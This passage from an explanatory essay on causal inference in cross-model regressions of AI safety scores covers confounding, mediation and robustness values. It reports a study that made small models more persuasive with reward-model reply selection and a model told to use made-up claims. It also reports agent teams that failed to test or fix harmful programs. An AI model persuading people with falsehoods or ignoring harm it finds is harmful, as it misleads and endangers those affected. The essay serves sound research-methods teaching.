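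Plaut also collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks by 27 models to build the training set. Among the attempts selected for training, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), but across the models that Plaut then trained, the two were strongly and negatively related ($R^2 = 0.77$). An analyst who saw only the attempts might have wrongly inferred that a developer could improve either score without affecting the other. Even training for both at once gave another point on the same line, although the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful.

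### Separating scale from tuning in a persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a cross-model regression on a misuse score. In the study, 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments in which AI models tried to change people's political views. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A model's score was the average difference in agreement between people who talked with it and a control group who had no such conversation. A higher score means a greater potential for misuse.

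The researchers assigned people to models at random, so each score measures a causal effect of talking with that model. They could not assign scale to models at random, so regressing the scores on scale has the usual problems of an observational regression. They measured scale as the logarithm of training compute.

To separate scale from tuning, Hackenburg and colleagues tuned base versions of Llama and Qwen models on the same 100,000 general conversations. They compared these with models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which companies had tuned in their own undisclosed ways.

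| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten times the compute, models with identical tuning | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Ten times the compute, models tuned by their developers | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among the models with the same tuning, persuasion was clearly associated with scale. The association was weaker among the companies' own versions because differences in tuning obscured it, and the difference between the two slopes was larger than chance would easily explain. An analyst with data only on the companies' own versions might have concluded that scale hardly matters for persuasion.

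The figure of +1.83 is closer to a direct effect than to a total one, because the tuning is the same at every size. It may still include some confounding, because the models with identical tuning came from only two families, and those with the most compute were all Llama models. If Llama's training text was better for persuasion, the estimate for compute would include part of that advantage, since identical tuning doesn't remove differences that arose before it.

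Tuning also made a large difference by itself. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale, although OpenAI has not published the details. Their regression predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute, so one update appears to have had a larger effect.

They then tested two methods of making Llama 3.1 8B and 405B more persuasive, in every combination. One was supervised fine-tuning on the most successful earlier conversations. The other used a reward model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Picking replies added 2.32 points, while fine-tuning added 0.26, which could be due to chance. There was no sign that the methods worked better or worse together.

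With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 6 to 9 points and matched the older GPT-4o. Someone who ranked models by size to decide which ones to worry about would have missed it. Picking replies added only 0.63 points on average for models that companies had already tuned, perhaps because their replies varied less.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a more worrying association, that the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce more false claims. This might mean that falsehoods help to persuade, so they instructed a version of Llama 405B to use made-up information. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that persuasive models make many claims of every kind and get more of them wrong. However, the test was fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by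 only 2.5 percentage points.

### Small models, added training and single recipes

A change may affect the models in an experiment differently from the models in a regression. Liu and colleagues' regressions covered models with up to 110 billion parameters, mostly trained on between 50 billion and 3 trillion tokens. The test models had 460 million parameters and saw 10 billion tokens, a tenth of their training schedule. Small models answer many test questions no better than chance, so the experiment could miss an effect on truthfulness that would be large in bigger models.

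Short training can mislead in the same way. If Vennemeyer and colleagues had stopped at 50,000 tokens, they would have reported that the six objectives were about equally safe. Howe and colleagues avoided some of this problem by repeating their experiments at many model sizes, which shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with size. Their largest model was still much smaller than the leading models, so applying the trend to those models requires assuming that it continues.

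Most safety experiments also change the fine-tuning rather than the pretraining, because fine-tuning is much cheaper. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost of their largest training runs at $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. But their models, like Plaut's, had already been safety-tuned. Such experiments measure the effect of a second round of tuning, whereas a tuning coefficient compares tuned models with untuned ones. The first round might have a much larger effect.

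Plaut and Vennemeyer et al. also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. This limits how far the training can alter the model. Companies that retrain all the parameters may see larger or different changes in safety.

Changing one thing at a time measures its effect only for the recipe tested. König and colleagues define the effect of a training choice for a particular recipe, and the experiments with Llama and Qwen show how much the recipe can matter. If an experiment on Qwen finds a smaller effect than a cross-model regression, the regression may be confounded, or Qwen may respond less than the average model. Repeating the experiment in several model families would help to distinguish these explanations. Trying every combination of two changes, as in the persuasion study, shows whether one alters the effect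 of the other, but each further change doubles the number of training runs.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues covered many training recipes with less compute by giving 56 existing models the same extra training. This approach can test choices that a developer can add at the end of training, but not the effect of model size or of leaving web text out of pretraining, since both require training a new model from scratch.

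## Reporting a cross-model regression without the fallacy

Researchers who can't afford training experiments can still publish a cross-model regression without committing the Table 2 fallacy. The main change is to stop interpreting several coefficients from one regression as effects.

### A separate regression for each effect

The first step is to decide whether the question is descriptive or causal. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025), a primer for stroke researchers, recommends stating a causal question as a hypothetical experiment. For model size, the experiment might be to train one recipe at 10 billion and at 100 billion parameters and compare the violation rates. The researcher must then specify whether the larger model gets its usual extra tuning, which determines whether the question concerns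 the total effect of size or a direct effect.

The next step is to draw a causal diagram. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers must propose and defend a causal structure before they choose covariates, because adjusting for the wrong ones can make an estimate worse than adjusting for none. The diagram should include likely causes that are missing from the dataset, because they determine which effects can't be estimated from the data. If several diagrams are plausible, Churilov and colleagues advise running the analysis that each one implies and reporting how the results differ.

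The researcher then uses the diagram to choose an adjustment set for each effect. If the diagram is incomplete, the researcher can use the primer's rule of thumb. Among variables settled before the training choice, the rule includes those that affect the choice, the score or both, and proxies for unmeasured common causes of the two. It excludes any variable that affects the choice but has no other connection with the score. For preference tuning, the price of human feedback might be such a variable.

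The primer warns against choosing covariates by how much they improve the regression's fit. Liu and colleagues chose theirs in roughly this way, which suited their aim of predicting scores, but the method doesn't distinguish confounders from mediators.

Suppose a model's release date affects its size, tuning and violation rate, its size affects its tuning and violation rate, and its tuning affects its violation rate. The table below adds one hidden cause at a time to this diagram. The developer's resources affect size and the violation rate, and its attention to safety affects tuning and the violation rate.

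| Question | Label | Covariates in the regression | If resources are unrecorded | If attention to safety is unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do violation rates differ between larger and smaller models? | Descriptive | Size | Answered | Answered |
| What if a developer builds a larger model and tunes it as usual? | Total effect of size | Size, date | No available regression | Identified |
| What if it builds a larger model with the same tuning? | Direct effect of size | Size, tuning, date | No available regression | No available regression |
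| What if it tunes a model more? | Total effect of tuning | Tuning, size, date | Identified | No available regression |

The last two rows use the same regression, so a conventional table would print both coefficients side by side, even if only the tuning coefficient can be read as an effect. Where no available regression identifies an effect, the published table should show "not identified" instead of the nearest available number. If neither cause is recorded, the table can include only the descriptive row.

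Release date has no row because its coefficient can only describe a trend.

### What to do with the other coefficients

The regression for tuning also produces coefficients for size and date, and researchers disagree about whether to publish them. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, an earlier version of their paper on controls, recommend leaving such coefficients out of the results or moving them to an appendix. They make an exception for a regression that includes every relevant influence on the outcome, but think this is rarely possible. They also point out that some methods never produce these coefficients, such as matching, which compares treated cases with similar untreated ones and gives no estimate for the variables used to match them.

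But Hünermund and Louw also report that reviewers of their own papers asked them to interpret the controls, arguing that this could help researchers who study related questions.

Westreich and Greenland are more permissive. They would let a table include other coefficients if the text states which type of effect each one estimates and the regression adjusts for that effect's confounders. But they also suggest printing only the estimates for the primary exposure and listing the covariates in a footnote, which is close to Hünermund and Louw's position. This leaves room to show the same effect under several causal diagrams.

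A shorter table may also improve the analysis. Westreich and Greenland suspect that researchers who expect to print every coefficient prefer covariates that are easy to print. Such a researcher might fit a straight line for size even when a curve would adjust better, because a flexible curve needs several terms whose separate coefficients mean little.

Westreich and Greenland also note that direct effects can be useful to other researchers. Researchers studying HIV and stroke without data on smoking can estimate the resulting bias from another study's figure for the direct effect of smoking. The same correction works for AI models. In the invented example without hidden causes, a regression on tuning alone gives −8.5 points. Models with one standard deviation more tuning are half a standard deviation larger. Another team might have published the size coefficient of +3 at fixed tuning. Omitting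 size therefore added 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, and subtracting this gives −10, the true effect of tuning.

The correction can work even if the published coefficient is not a causal effect. When resources are hidden, as in case A, a regression on tuning alone gives −13, and the size coefficient at fixed tuning is −6. Subtracting 0.5 × (−6) from −13 again gives −10. The correction requires both teams to have studied similar models, but it is a good reason to publish a coefficient even when nobody should interpret it causally.

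Readers also need the full table to predict a new model's score from the regression, and researchers who repeat the analysis need it to check their results. Coefficients can suggest experiments too, as the associations with web text and code did for Liu and colleagues.

Hünermund and Louw reject the related argument that reporting control coefficients helps researchers combine results from many studies, because they see little benefit in combining biased estimates. Their objection is sound for estimating causal effects, but it doesn't apply to prediction, replication or the correction above. A reasonable compromise is to give each effect one row in the main table and put the complete regression in an appendix, with a note that not all of its coefficients are effects.

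### When "associated with" is enough

Writing only "associated with" is an adequate defense of a conventional table only if the paper's advice doesn't rely on a causal effect. Churilov and colleagues recommend this phrase for descriptive studies and would reserve "affects" and "impacts" for causal ones. An association is enough for choosing among existing models, but advising developers to train larger ones relies on size having an effect, even if the results section never uses a causal verb.

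The choice of covariates can also reveal a causal aim. Churilov and colleagues argue that confounding is a causal concept, so a purely descriptive study has no reason to adjust for it. Researchers who add release date to remove confounding are therefore asking a causal question.

Churilov and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to separate measuring an association from estimating a causal effect. A study compared stroke patients who had a clot removed through a blood vessel with patients who did not, and a reviewer asked for adjustment for more confounders. Churilov and colleagues say the request was wrong because the study only aimed to measure an association. But doctors would probably use such a comparison to decide whom to treat, and for that purpose the reviewer's concern was justified.

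Nakao and Takemoto could replace "primary determinants" with a sentence such as "Among open-weight models released at the same time, larger ones had lower violation rates." If they also wanted to advise developers, they would have to state the causal diagram under which that difference is an effect of size.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) has a good example of this kind of wording. The researchers asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Their regression covers 1,054 runs of the task with five Claude models, and each data point is one run rather than one model.

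Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than the basic team, and teams in which one agent was responsible for the whole system's safety scored 26 points higher. The researchers then added three behaviors to the regression: whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harmful results or tried to fix them. This reduced the single agents' advantage from 24 points to 4, so the behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of it.

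Srinivasan and colleagues call the total effects of the team setups causal because they assigned the setups at random. They say the share attributed to the three behaviors is not causal because they only observed those behaviors.

In the same regression, discovering harm has a coefficient of −17.6 points. A reader who commits the Table 2 fallacy could conclude that agents make a program less safe by finding its faults. Srinivasan and colleagues write only that runs with a discovery scored lower when the other variables were held fixed. One likely reason is that agents discover harm when their program works badly.

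The coefficient also reflects an odd comparison. A run counted as a fix attempt only if an agent had discovered harm, so controlling for fix attempts means comparing runs in which agents discovered harm but didn't try to fix it with runs in which they discovered none. Attempting a fix has a coefficient of +35.8 points, so runs with both a discovery and an attempted fix scored about 18 points higher than runs with neither, given the same setup, model and testing.

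The abstract is worded less carefully than the paper's caveat. It states that agents' failure to take responsibility "substantially accounts for the safety gap", which many readers will take as a causal claim. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviors accounted for only 16% of the single agents' advantage, and even that share could be due to chance.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

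Calling a coefficient a total effect assumes that the regression has adjusted for every common cause. Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong this assumption would have to be to change the result. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) introduced a measure for this, the robustness value, which a reader can calculate from an ordinary regression table.

The calculation describes a hidden cause by two shares. $R_D^2$ is the share of the exposure's variance that the hidden cause explains, after the other covariates have explained what they can. $R_Y^2$ is the corresponding share for the outcome, after the exposure and the other covariates. A hidden cause that biases the coefficient away from zero accounts for the whole estimate when

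$$\sqrt{R_Y^2 \times \frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}} = f, \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

Here $t$ is the coefficient divided by its ordinary standard error (a clustered one would give the wrong $f$), and $df$ is the degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of coefficients. The robustness value, $RV$, is the answer when the two shares are equal. Setting both to $RV$ gives $RV^2/(1-RV) = f^2$, and the solution is

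$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

Nakao and Takemoto analyzed 45 models and estimated three coefficients, including the intercept, so $df$ is 42. For size, $t$ is −4.16, so $f$ is 4.16/6.48 = 0.642 and

$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{0.170 + 1.648} - 0.412\right) \approx 0.47$$

A hidden cause that explained about 47% of the residual variance in both size and violation rate would reduce the size coefficient to zero.

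| | Size | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | −4.16 | −5.60 |
| $f$ | 0.642 | 0.864 |
| Robustness value | 47% | 57% |
| Robustness value for losing significance at the 5% level | 28% | 42% |
| Share of the covariate's variance needed if the hidden cause explains all remaining variance in violation rate | 29% | 43% |

The last row is a worst case. A hidden cause that explained less than 29% of the residual variance in size could not reduce the size coefficient to zero, however strongly it influenced violation rates. A hidden cause that explained only 20% of the residual variance in violation rate would need to explain 67% of the residual variance in size to reduce the coefficient to zero.

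These values look high beside the robustness value of 13.9% in the main example from Cinelli and Hazlett, a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less favorable to peace. The $t$ in that example is 4.18, almost the same as for model size, but the regression has 783 degrees of freedom, and a much weaker association produces the same $t$ in a larger dataset. A coefficient barely significant at the 5% level would have a robustness value of about 27% with 42 degrees of freedom and 7% with 783. Researchers who report only significant results from small datasets will therefore always report fairly high robustness values.

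Someone still has to judge whether a hidden cause that strong is likely. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires such direct judgments about the size of the bias. A developer's wealth probably can't explain nearly half of the remaining variation in model size, because developers often release small and large versions of a model on the same day. Intended use is a stronger candidate, because a developer planning a model for phones has to keep it small and may also spend less on its safety. The 47% threshold also applies to all hidden causes combined, so several moderate ones could be enough.

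Cinelli and Hazlett suggest judging how strong a hidden cause might be by comparing it with a recorded covariate. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise seem to have attacked people within a village indiscriminately, so gender was probably the most important influence on who was harmed. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the residual variance in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, too little to explain away the estimated effect of injury on attitudes. This comparison is convincing only if researchers have recorded the most important causes. A cross-model regression on size and date has no such covariate for comparison, because it leaves out training data and tuning.

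The robustness value needs a correction if the exposure is the same for every model from a developer, such as whether the developer has a published safety policy. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, shows that without the correction, the robustness value makes a result look more fragile than it is. A hidden cause that is also the same for all of a developer's models can't explain why their scores differ from one another, but the usual calculation assumes it could.

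The correction divides $f$ by the square root of the share of residual outcome variance that lies between groups. Strezhnev applied it to a study of whether people in counties more exposed to rising seas support climate measures more. In that study, 32% of the residual variance lay between counties, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. The correction doesn't apply to Nakao and Takemoto's estimates, because size and release date vary within families.

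The robustness value addresses confounding but not mediation. In the invented example without hidden causes, even with a robustness value of 90%, the regression would still estimate the direct effect of size, +3, rather than the total effect, −2. Likewise, the 57% for release date does not cover any part of the trend that works through size.

Adding a mediator to a regression can reduce another variable's coefficient to zero, just as adding a confounder can. If Nakao and Takemoto added tuning to their regression and the size coefficient fell to zero, the result would not show whether tuning was a mediator or a confounder. If larger models have lower violation rates only because developers tune them more, tuning is a mediator and size still has a total effect.

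Separating an effect into direct and indirect parts requires a different sensitivity analysis, because unmeasured confounders of the mediator can also bias the estimates. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) develops one for a common method that compares regressions with and without the mediators. Cinelli and Hazlett's original approach can't be applied directly when there are several mediators, such as preference tuning and data filtering.
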